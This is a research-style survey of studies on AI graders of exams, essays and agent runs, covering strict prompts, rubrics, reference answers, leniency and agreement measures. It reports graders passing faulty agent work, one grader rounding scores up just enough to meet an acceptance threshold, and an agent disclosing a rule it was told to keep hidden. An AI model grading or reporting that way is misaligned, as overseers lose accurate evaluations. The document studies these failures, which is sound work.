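The most detailed study of strict wording uses student exams, not agent work. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., September 2026) compared AI graders on a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had marked each student's code out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.6 points on average. The AI graders received the questions, rubric and reference solutions, along with a short preamble that described the grader as strict, rigorous, exacting or lenient. The default was "a strict but fair teaching assistant", so even the neutral condition contained the word "strict".

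With the strict preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave marks at least 8 points from the human marks on average. The human average was about 26, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B both averaged 0.00, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 5.75. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student no marks for a question on which both human graders had awarded the full 12, although the marks listed in its explanation added up to 10.

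The rigorous and exacting preambles did far less damage. Under each, only 2 of the 13 open models tested were off by 8 points or more. Besides using a different adjective, the strict preamble added two rules. The grader had to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and could not give partial credit if the task didn't run correctly.

To separate the effect of tone from that of the rules, Habibullah and colleagues kept both rules and changed only the adjective. The average error moved by about one to two points, in no consistent direction. Mistral Small still gave almost no marks when "fair" replaced "harsh". When they added "harsh" to the neutral preamble without the rules, the error rose by less than a point for all five models tested. The ban on partial credit alone was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small stop grading.

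The cause of these errors is still unknown. One possible explanation is that the ban contradicts a rubric that awards points for each part of the answer. Removing the itemised breakdown from the prompt should then have reduced the errors, but it made them larger in all five models tested.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were more stable, but the strict preamble made them less accurate too. The average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points for GPT-5.5, from 3.5 to 5.2 for Claude Opus 5, and from 1.9 to 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lenient preamble cut GPT-5.4's error from 4.7 to 2.7 points because that model had been marking too low.

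The same strict preamble gave a different result on a second exam, in machine learning. Most open models marked its 1,038 students too generously under the default preamble. The strict preamble made 7 of the 17 models more accurate and 10 less accurate. The more a model had over-marked by default, the more the strict preamble tended to help it (a correlation of −0.73 between the default bias and the change in error). A threshold shift would produce this pattern, because taking marks away improves accuracy only if the grader had been giving too many.

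Training on human marks made the wording of the preamble matter much less. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams. Afterwards, the three harsh preambles raised the models' average error by at most 0.32 points, but the lenient one still changed one model's average error by up to 1.8 points.

### A rubric made of penalties

A rubric can also require strict grading by deducting points for errors. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (July 2026), Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues used a rubric they describe as dominated by penalties. Native-speaking experts graded 302 answers that three models gave to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, adding points for required content and deducting points for each error. The study covers single answers, so it doesn't involve agents either.

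One example question asked for the slang names of two Iraqi banknotes. The model's answer earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 in penalties, for a score of −70%. Five AI graders received the same criteria and weights, but not the experts' verdicts. The table shows the average difference between their scores and the experts', in percentage points.

| Grader | Average difference, with sign | Average size of the difference |
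|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 |

Four of the five models gave higher scores than the experts did. The figures in the second column are much larger than those in the first because the first column counts the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Most of the disagreement on individual answers therefore did not come from consistent leniency. This is clearest for Grok 4.3, which had the smallest positive bias and the largest typical error.

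Part of the leniency comes from how the experts built the rubric. They wrote penalty criteria only for errors they had already found in the answer, so the correct verdict on every penalty was that the error was present. A grader could go wrong on a penalty only by missing the error, which raises the score. In the banknote example, missing one six-point and one five-point penalty would lift the score from −70% to −41%. Even a grader that made mistakes at random would look lenient on these items. But a grader that ticked every penalty without reading the answer would have got them all right, because the experts had already found the errors.

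The smaller differences in the table mean little, because a single expert graded each answer. Abdoli and colleagues also found that their Egyptian experts were more lenient than their Iraqi ones. The instructions told the AI graders to act as language experts but didn't demand severity, so the study doesn't test whether demanding it would have helped. It does suggest that penalties alone don't make a grader strict.

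### The case that a good rubric is enough

Lin is much more favourable to rubrics in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026), and argues that small models can grade as reliably as expensive ones if they have an explicit rubric. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. In the test, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers.

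The choice of grader hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. More expensive models gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones. Blank answers always got zero, and the official answers earned 99% of full marks on average.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Reliability, the share of score variation that reflects the answers rather than the grader, stayed about the same (0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria). When Lin removed the official answer as well, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks and reliability fell to 0.628. The graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could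 work out themselves, but they mostly lost that ability on questions they could check only against the official answer.

Habibullah and colleagues saw the same pattern with one of their graders, Gemini Flash-Lite. On average, it marked 1.8 points too low with the reference solution and 3.3 points too high without it. Removing the grading guidelines or the itemised breakdown changed its average error by at most 0.12 points. Since this study did have human marks, it supports Lin's claim that the reference solution has the most effect on the grader's marks.

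Lin's own experiment had no human markers, so its graders could agree with one another and still all be too lenient. Even the weakest set of answers earned 79% of full marks, which left few clear failures for a grader to pass by mistake. On essays, the graders gave all six writers nearly the same marks under every version of the rubric. Without human marks, nobody can tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't distinguish them.

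Other studies show that a grader with the official answer can still err in either direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI grader with two human raters on legal questions. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers (a false-fail rate of 15%) and wrongly accepted 0.9% (a false-pass rate of about 3%). It tended to reject correct answers that were less specific than the official one.

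In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found the opposite lean, toward passing wrong answers. They gave ten models 600 difficult questions with verified answers and asked whether another model's responses were correct. The graders were 96.5% accurate on average, but with a minimal prompt, 81% of their errors were false passes. A longer prompt with detailed rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure cut that share to 52% but left accuracy almost unchanged, so it mostly replaced false passes with false fails. A grader with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 questions, and the longer prompt would change these from about 17 false passes and 4 false fails to 11 and 10. Changing the model affected the direction of the errors more than changing the prompt did. The reference labels came partly from the graders' own consensus, so the accuracy figure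 is less certain than the shift in the type of error.

### Which instructions help with agent work

A reference answer helps by giving the grader information it would otherwise have to work out, and a concrete requirement can do the same. All five graders in the Arabic study scored closer to the experts on linguistic questions than on cultural ones. The criteria for linguistic questions usually named specific forms to look for, while cultural questions often required a native speaker's sense of what sounds right. GPT-5.4's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 8.2 points on linguistic questions and 12.2 on cultural ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the questions differed in other ways too. Telling a grader to be harsh adds no such information, and banning partial credit can override what the rubric already contains.

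In the phone case task from the start, a reference answer could name the cheapest opaque case in the shop. A concrete criterion could require the trajectory to show that the agent sorted the matching cases by price or compared their prices. Either would give the grader something definite to check. An instruction to be strict would still leave the grader to decide what counts as opaque and how much evidence of a price comparison is enough.

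But agent tasks often don't allow a complete official answer. A coding agent can fix the same bug in several ways, and a grader given a reference solution may reject fixes that don't resemble it, as happened with the legal answers. Concrete criteria don't guarantee a better tradeoff either. The rubrics Andrade and colleagues gave their web grader made it reject more bad runs, but also more good ones.

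## Where in the grading process the leniency arises

A grader reads the evidence, compares it with each criterion, awards points and turns the points into a verdict. It can be too generous at any of these stages, and the right remedy depends on which one. An instruction to be strict won't help if the grader missed the decisive step in a run, but it might help if the grader found the step and judged it too leniently. Even a grader that makes no mistakes will pass poor work if the rubric requires too little.

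Most studies publish only the final verdicts, which don't show where an error began. In the more useful studies, researchers read the graders' explanations, compared the scores with the verdict, or planted faults.

### Evidence taken on trust

The record of a run mixes the agent's account of its work with the results its tools returned. For example, it may contain the agent's statement that it will run the tests, followed by the command and an error. Peng and colleagues instructed their human annotators not to count a stated plan as a completed action, and to check both the tool call and its result. The annotators needed positive evidence to pass a criterion. They couldn't pass it just because the agent's behaviour looked reasonable or because they saw no violation.

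The AI graders worked from a looser prompt. For coding runs, it directed them to the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, but didn't mention the results the tools returned. It defined success as clearly following the requirement, and failure as clearly violating it or not following it when it applied. These definitions leave it somewhat unclear how to grade a run with no clear sign either way. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether this difference in instructions mattered, but a grader that follows such a prompt closely could easily accept the agent's account of what happened.

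In one published error of this kind, a research report had to stay within 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it based on the report's overall time frame and missed older material in the body.

Long records also make evidence easy to overlook. When Peng and colleagues asked graders to check four or five criteria in one call instead of one, every model they tested became less accurate on coding runs, often by more than 10 points of balanced accuracy. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two criteria per call. On research reports, which are about a seventh as long, the changes were smaller and mixed. The runs and criteria were the same however many criteria each call covered, so the graders evidently missed things they could find when checking one criterion at a time. It is unclear from the figures whether the extra errors were mostly false passes.

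Planted faults give a clearer view, because the researchers know what the grader should find. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) converted 23 machine-learning papers into structured packages with separate files for claims, experiments, code and abandoned approaches. They planted five faults in each package and had an AI grader audit it.

| Planted fault | Found, out of 23 |
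|---|---|
| A claim that cites a non-existent experiment | 23 |
| A claim for an approach that the package records as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| A main claim with no statement of what would refute it | 21 |
| An experiment that refers to a non-existent claim | 5 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the last result to the grader working claim by claim, so that it rarely came across an experiment that no claim referred to. A harsher grader working the same way would miss the same experiments, but a short script that checks every reference would find them all.

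Misplaced trust in the agent's own account can't explain all of the leniency. Andrade and colleagues' graders still passed many failed web runs when shown only screenshots and descriptions of actions, with none of the agent's prose.

### Criteria that are only partly met

A grader can have the right evidence and still misjudge whether it meets the criterion. Peng and colleagues compared the reasons that leading models gave for their wrong verdicts with the human annotators' reasons, and found two main kinds of error. In "partial satisfaction", the grader counts fragmentary evidence as meeting the whole criterion, which produces false passes. In "requirement expansion", it adds a condition that the rubric doesn't contain, such as a particular wording, which produces false fails.

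In one clear case of partial satisfaction, the criterion required a table row in a research report to give a study's title, an F-test statistic and a point about industry diversification. The row for that study was informative, but it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead of the required fields. Qwen3.5-27B still passed it.

The earlier case of the secret key is subtler. The agent's hidden instructions told it never to reveal secrets from .env files, which store passwords and keys, and never to mention this rule to the user. When the user asked for a payment key from such a file, the agent replied that it couldn't paste the key because the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets, and it gave the rule's name.

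That reply obeyed one part of the instructions and broke the other. The criterion covered only the part it broke, but the grader still passed the run because the agent had refused to reveal secrets.

The evidence was easy to find here, because the agent broke the rule in the same sentence as its refusal. The grader's reason was true, but it was about whether the agent had protected the key, not whether it had broken the rule. If the rubric also had a separate criterion for protecting the key, the agent would get credit for that twice and lose no points for breaking the rule.

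Graders also replace a criterion with a more general norm. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user's request was in English. In another run, the agent had to read any file before editing it. It created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it on the grounds that the agent already knew the contents. This pass is defensible if the rule is meant to prevent blind edits, but the annotators applied the rule literally, which makes it a false pass. Some measured leniency is probably disagreement between the grader and the annotators about how literally to read a rule.

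Requirement expansion seems to be the opposite error, in which the grader demands more than the criterion does. In one case, a research answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public repositories, as the criterion required. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer because it never explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard. Instructions to demand explicit evidence could easily encourage such errors, which may be why the strict prompt hurt some of the better graders.

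Peng and colleagues don't report how many errors belong to each kind, but they show that one grader's errors were consistent across repeated runs. They ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on each coding criterion in their sample. It was right in most runs on about 80% of the criteria. On the rest, a single run was correct only 10.5% of the time. If these had been close calls, the figure would have been nearer to 50%, so the grader was consistently misreading these criteria.

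### Faults that cost no points

In the planted-fault experiment, the grader also scored each package from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, one of which was how well the claims agreed with the record of abandoned approaches. The rubric set this score at 1 if the record contradicted the claims and at 2 if the record was only boilerplate. Each of the 23 packages now contained a claim for an approach that its own record listed as a dead end. In 22 of them, the grader flagged this contradiction as critical but still gave the dimension a 3 or a 4.

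In these cases, the grader found the fault and labelled it with the highest severity, but its score did not reflect that label. The errors therefore can't come from missed evidence or a misread criterion. The grader may have weighed a single bad claim against an otherwise sound package, as a human reviewer might, though the rubric did not allow this.

Liu and colleagues also found that in 17 of the 23 packages, the grader wrongly rounded its overall mean up just far enough to meet the acceptance threshold. Random arithmetic mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the threshold. Lowering one of the six scores from a 3 or a 4 to the prescribed 1 would have reduced the mean by 0.33 or 0.5, probably leaving many of these packages too far below the threshold to be rounded up.

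The experiment used one grader and artificial faults, and the contradiction between findings and scores comes from a single type of fault. Still, it separates noticing a problem from penalising it more cleanly than any of the agent studies do. Liu and colleagues conclude that models should produce findings and that a fixed rule should compute the verdict.

AI graders are similarly lenient when marking mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems, with every step marked by experts. Four AI graders received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer. They matched the expert's total exactly on 26% to 38% of answers. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the answers, matched it on 82% and never differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough to apply consistently.

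Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 64 answers. Mao and colleagues sorted these with the help of a model and then had experts correct the results:

- In 26 cases, the disagreement was about how serious an error was. The grader often gave partial credit after a calculation error for reasoning that wasn't there.
- In 20 cases, the grader was too relaxed about a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition in a proof.
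- In 18 cases, skipped steps or an unusual layout confused the grader.

Of the 64 large disagreements, 46 (72%) fall into categories in which the grader tended to be generous. The categories don't show whether the grader noticed the error and excused it, as in the planted-fault experiment, or missed it.

The same graders did better on answers written by AI models than on these human answers. Mao and colleagues had models of varying ability answer the same problems in the role of a student, and the experts marked those answers the same way. The table gives the percentage of marks that were off by two points or more.

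| Grader | Student answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49 | 43 |

The students' mistakes were more varied than those in AI-written answers, and their next steps were much harder for a small language model to predict. Changing the surface style of the answers did not close the gap. Agent work is also written by models, so the student figures probably overstate the grading errors to expect on it. But even on AI-written answers, the best of the four graders made a large error about one time in eight when given a full solution.

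### Verdicts that don't follow from the scores

Many graders score each criterion and then give an overall verdict, which need not agree with the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures this agreement using schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a grader's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores account for.

To calculate it, they fit a formula that predicts each overall verdict from the criterion scores:

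$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the verdict on item i, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion j, and each $\beta_j$ is a weight chosen to fit the data as well as possible. The last term, $\epsilon_i$, is whatever the scores fail to predict. Schematic adherence is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. A value of 1 means that the criterion scores fully determine the verdict, and 0 means that they account for none of it. Feuer and colleagues also fit a more flexible formula, with squares and products of the scores, and keep the higher of the two results.

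On a benchmark of 500 chat questions, each grader compared two answers per question for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. By this measure, the criterion scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 71% when the model reasoned before answering and about 90% when it didn't.

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the instructions told graders to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. Correctness could count for more on a mathematics question and style for more on a poem, and a formula with one set of weights for all questions can't account for such adjustments. They are unlikely to explain most of a 90% gap, however. The graders were also older models comparing chat answers, and newer graders of agent runs may be more consistent.

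Adherence measures whether a grader's verdict follows from its scores, so it can miss leniency in the scores themselves. The invented rubric for the phone case gives four points for establishing that the case is the cheapest. If a grader wrongly awards those points and then passes the run, its verdict follows from its scores, and adherence doesn't reveal the error. The measure can detect a grader that withholds the points but still passes the run when the rule requires every criterion to be met. Low adherence alone doesn't show leniency, because a verdict can also be harsher than the scores warrant.

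Feuer and colleagues also found that the five criteria produced nearly identical rankings, with correlations often above 0.93. Correctness and conciseness shouldn't correlate that closely, even though good answers tend to be good in several ways. One general impression seems to have influenced all five scores. If so, splitting a verdict into criteria gives less protection than it appears to, because an agent that makes a good impression scores higher on every criterion.

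### Standards that ask too little

A grader can read the evidence correctly and apply every criterion as written, but still be too generous if the criteria leave out something important. Software tests are a good example because they apply a standard without any judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review of the same code, though neither comparison used an AI grader.

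In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found none fit to merge into the projects without changes. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't properly implement the main function. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time people had taken to do the original tasks.

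Four submissions are very few, and the reviewers weren't the maintainers who decide what these projects accept. In a March 2026 follow-up, METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 submissions by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written the code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and would merge only 68% of them, so their decisions were far from consistent. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code that had passed the tests.

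The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid solution. In a small check of rejected code covering 27 issues, the maintainers found only one issue where this had happened.

Whether these tests are too lax depends on what the score is meant to measure. Some of the maintainers' objections concerned style and project conventions, which matter little to someone who only wants a bug fixed. But the maintainers also rejected code that didn't solve the reported problem or that broke something else, and such code fails under any interpretation of the task. METR adds that a human developer would normally revise the code after feedback, while the agents had one attempt, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do.

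The same weakness affects AI graders in two ways. A grader will pass the same inadequate code if its rubric only restates what the tests check. And if researchers use test results as the reference labels, a stricter grader that fails the code will appear to make false fails, as happened with the canvas print.

### What might cause it

These studies show where errors arise but not why so many of them favour the agent. One possible cause is that developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate agreeable answers highly, a model could learn a general habit of approving what it sees. This is plausible but has little direct support, because none of the studies above compares a model before and after such training. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs and more permissive on research reports, since a general habit of approval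 should have raised its marks on both.

Alternatively, the grader may reach a conclusion early and then rationalise it. In the phone case run, the grader justified a purchase that ignored the price requirement. Andrade and colleagues' two-step method may have worked because the model set its standard for good work before the run could influence it, which would fit this account. But it may also have worked because a written standard gives the grader more to check against. Extended reasoning improved detection too, which it shouldn't have done if the grader reasoned only to defend its first impression.

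A third explanation is that graders may compress marks toward the middle of the scale, which inflates weak work and deflates strong work. The best evidence comes from the OpRaise project, led from Cambridge, which had AI models mark 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. According to ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, the models agreed with the human markers on the degree band for only 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university, and did worst at the boundaries between bands and on the best and weakest work.

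*AI与人* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the project, reports that the models marked down essays that had earned 75 from human markers and marked up those that had earned 50. They did this even with the full marking criteria and the expected distribution of marks. They also favoured longer essays with a wider vocabulary. The University of Cambridge notes that the models gave the same or similar marks each time, and that their marks were much closer to one another's than to the human markers'. Averaging the marks of several models would therefore not have removed the problem.

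Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study that found AI tools typically give higher average marks than people. Either a general upward shift in marks or compression toward a point above the human average could produce this result.

The effect of compression on a pass or fail depends on the pass mark. Suppose a grader moves every mark 40% of the way toward 60:

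$$\text{AI mark} = 60 + 0.6 \times (\text{human mark} - 60)$$

Suppose a grader gives 42 to an essay worth 30 and 69 to an essay worth 75. The grader looks lenient in a course with a pass mark of 40, because the first essay passes when it should fail, and strict in a course with a pass mark of 70, because the second fails when it should pass.

Some of the compression may also be a statistical effect. A very high mark partly reflects how generous the marker was that day, so a second human marker would, on average, give the same essay a somewhat lower mark. Only compression beyond what a second human marker would produce is a fault of the AI grader.

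Compression toward the middle of the scale explains some of the agent evidence poorly. The confidence scores that Andrade and colleagues collected clustered at the top. The planted-fault experiment gives mixed evidence, because scores of 3 and 4 in place of a 1 look like compression, but means that cross the acceptance line through rounding do not. The causes probably differ between settings, with compression more important for graded essays and an early favourable impression for web tasks.

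One experiment that could separate a habit of approval from compression is to plot the difference between AI and expert marks across the whole range of quality. A habit of approval should raise marks for good and bad work alike, up to the top of the scale, while compression should lower the marks of the best work. This requires reference labels with many grades, but most collections of agent runs are labelled only pass or fail.

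To test for rationalising, researchers could have one grader read the run and list its faults, then have a second grader score it from only that list and the rubric. If the second grader gave the low scores the rubric prescribes, a favourable impression of the whole run would be the likely cause of the leniency. If it still gave a 3 for a critical contradiction, the cause would be how models use the scale or a general tendency to avoid low scores. It might also be informative to have a grader list its findings before it scores the dimensions, reversing the order that Liu and colleagues describe. To test the approval account, researchers would need to compare the same model's grades for the same runs before and after its training on human ratings.

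## Measuring a grader against expert judgement

A grader's measured leniency depends on which work researchers sample, what the experts know when they label it, and which measure of agreement the researchers publish. A poor choice at any of these points can make a lenient grader look accurate.

### Running a validation study

The sample should resemble the work the grader will judge in use. It should come from agents of similar ability, since graders tend to catch a smaller share of a strong agent's failures. The sample also needs enough failed work, because false passes can only occur on failures. Researchers can add more failures, but must then reweight any figure that depends on the base rate, as Shi and colleagues did for desktop tasks.

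A grader should be tested on runs that were not used to develop it. Rosset and colleagues refined the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments, scoring its versions against the same 140 runs. It passed only 1% of the failures in those runs, but 8% of the failures in 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. Tuning may partly explain the difference, though the tasks and annotators also differed.

Before anyone labels the sample, the researchers write rules for borderline cases. For web tasks, Rosset and colleagues based the outcome on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user would accept a price of $5.95 reported as $6, but not a warranty the agent had bought without being asked. For trivia answers, Thakur and colleagues ruled that "December" was wrong if the correct answer was "December 20", and that extra details were acceptable if they were correct. The grader should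 receive the same rules as the experts, because otherwise the study partly measures the difference in instructions.

At least two qualified people then label each item independently, without seeing the grader's verdict. The outside annotators who labelled the web runs first practised on 10 runs with known answers. Ideally, annotators also don't know who did the work, but this is hard to ensure. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare work by AI models with work by people. The researchers removed the models' names from the files, but Grok's output sometimes mentioned Grok, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

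When two annotators disagree, a third can decide, or the two can recheck the evidence. Researchers should keep the original labels as well, because they show how often experts disagree. Dropping the disputed items would leave only the easier cases and make the grader look better than it is.

Finally, the researchers keep the grader's model and prompt unchanged and run the grader on the sample, preferably several times. The Universal Verifier's kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts. The researchers should count missing verdicts separately and publish the numbers of false passes and false fails, so that readers can calculate both error rates.

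### Four measures of agreement

Let s be the base rate according to the experts, t the share of successful work that the grader passes, and f its false-pass rate. Percent agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict:

$$p_o = s\,t + (1-s)(1-f)$$

Balanced accuracy gives successful and failed work equal weight, whatever the base rate:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t + (1-f)}{2}$$

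Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. If the grader passes a share q of all items, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = s\,q + (1-s)(1-q)$$

Here $p_e$ is how often the verdicts would match if the grader and the experts kept their own pass rates but chose at random which items to pass.

Mean signed error is the average of the grader's mark minus the expert's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the grader's and the expert's marks on item i, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

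$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - h_i) = q - s = (1-s)f - s(1-t)$$

A positive value means the grader overstates the success rate. Unlike the other three measures, this one shows the direction of the errors, although false passes and false fails still cancel each other out.

Suppose a grader passes 96% of good work and catches 25% of bad work, and 92.5% of the work is good. For 4,000 items, this gives:

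| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 3,552 | 148 | 3,700 |
| Bad work | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| All work | 3,777 | 223 | 4,000 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 3,627 items, or 91%. A grader that passed everything without reading it would agree with them on 92.5%. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The experts pass 92.5% of the items and the grader passes 94.4%, so chance agreement is 0.925 × 0.944 + 0.075 × 0.056, or about 0.878. Kappa is then (0.907 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.24. Balanced accuracy is 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mean signed error is only +1.9 percentage points, because there is so little bad work to pass by mistake.

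The following table shows how the same grader, with the same two error rates, would do on weaker work. It also includes Scott's pi, which Thakur and colleagues adopted after using kappa in an earlier version of their paper.

| Base rate | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Scott's pi | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 90.7% | 60.5% | 0.24 | 0.24 | +1.9 points |
| 50% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0.21 | 0.10 | +35.5 points |
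| 20% | 39.2% | 60.5% | 0.10 | −0.22 | +59.2 points |

Scott's pi has the same formula as kappa, except that it calculates chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates:

$$p_e = \bar{p}^{\,2} + (1-\bar{p})^2, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{s+q}{2}$$

Kappa corrects for chance agreement using each rater's own pass rate, so it doesn't fully penalize a grader for passing too much work. Pi counts the difference in pass rates as disagreement. When only 20% of the work is good, this grader passes 79% of it, and pi falls below zero while kappa stays positive. Pi is therefore better for detecting leniency, although the two barely differ when 92.5% of the work is good.

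### Fourteen models grading feedback on student programs

The error rates in this example are close to those that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). In that study, AI models corrected 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and wrote feedback on particular lines. The study did not involve agent work.

Experts labelled every item of feedback from six of these models. An item was valid if it identified a real mistake, suggested an improvement or merely explained the code, and invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist. Five of the six sets took about 200 person-hours to label, and the sixth already had labels from earlier work. Of the 5,973 items in total, 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

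Fourteen models then graded the feedback. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid items but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which might have made the graders more likely to accept it, although the prompt also warned that the feedback could be invalid.

A grader that catches more bad work than others can still be among the worst at estimating a success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid items, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. Its balanced accuracy is 69%, well above the 60.5% of the grader in the worked example. But by the formulas, at a base rate of 92.5%, it would agree with the experts on only 82% of items and understate the share of valid feedback by about 11 points.

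Jain and colleagues conclude that the graders systematically overestimate quality. This is the general pattern, but the largest single error, 17.6 points, was an underestimate. Experts accepted 92.8% of the feedback written by the model Qwen Coder Plus, while the graders' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The paper's absolute error figures don't show the direction of the error.

The graders also failed to return a usable verdict on 9.7% of items, often because they altered the text or line number of the feedback. Jain and colleagues recovered many of these verdicts by approximate matching, then corrected the scores with a minority veto and a regression model.

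Even after this repair, the graders' mistakes overlapped heavily. The 14 graders unanimously accepted 58% of the valid items but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones. Every grader missed more than a quarter of the invalid items (the paper gives both 26% and 29%). AI graders can all approve the same bad work, so their agreement is a poor substitute for expert labels.

### Separating error from the tendency to answer "correct"

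In the leniency model that Thakur and colleagues applied to trivia answers, a grader gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability $P_+$. A right answer can therefore pass through good judgement or luck, but a wrong one can pass only through luck:

$$t = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad f = (1-P_c)P_+$$

Solving these equations gives

$$P_c = t - f, \qquad P_+ = \frac{f}{1 - t + f}$$

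For the grader in the worked example, $P_c$ is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21 and $P_+$ is 0.75 / 0.79 = 0.95. It behaves as if it judged about a fifth of the items properly and passed almost all of the rest.

The model fits two parameters to two error rates, so it only describes those rates and can't show that a grader really guesses. The errors in the trivia study were also far from random. On one set of answers, GPT-4 caught 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete.

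Thakur and colleagues treat a $P_+$ above 0.5 as a sign of leniency, because at exactly 0.5 the false-pass and false-fail rates are equal. Whether the grader inflates scores is a different matter. Substituting the model into the formula for mean signed error gives

$$q - s = (1-P_c)(P_+ - s)$$

so the grader overstates the success rate only if $P_+$ is higher than the base rate. People accepted 70% of the trivia answers, averaged over the nine models that wrote them. GPT-4's $P_+$ of 0.69 counts as lenient by the first standard, but its scores averaged 1.2 points below the human ones. Llama 3 70B had the same $P_c$ of 0.87 and a $P_+$ of 0.90, and its scores averaged 2.7 points too high.

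JudgeLM, the only grader in that study that appeared strict, was probably lenient like the others. Under the formula, its published $P_+$ of 0.19 implies scores about 16 points below the human ones, but its scores in the same paper average 4.8 points above them, so the 0.19 is probably an error.

### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so no grader can match all of their labels. Researchers therefore often compare a grader's agreement with experts to the human ceiling, which is how much the experts agree among themselves. On trivia, individual raters reached a Scott's pi of 0.96 with the majority verdict, and the best AI graders reached 0.88. Because the human ceiling is so high here, the gap is clearly due to the graders.

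Professional work is harder to judge. For the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI published, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues also built a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They gave each verdict a value of 1 if it preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between an expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A is then the average of

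$$1 - |H - A|$$

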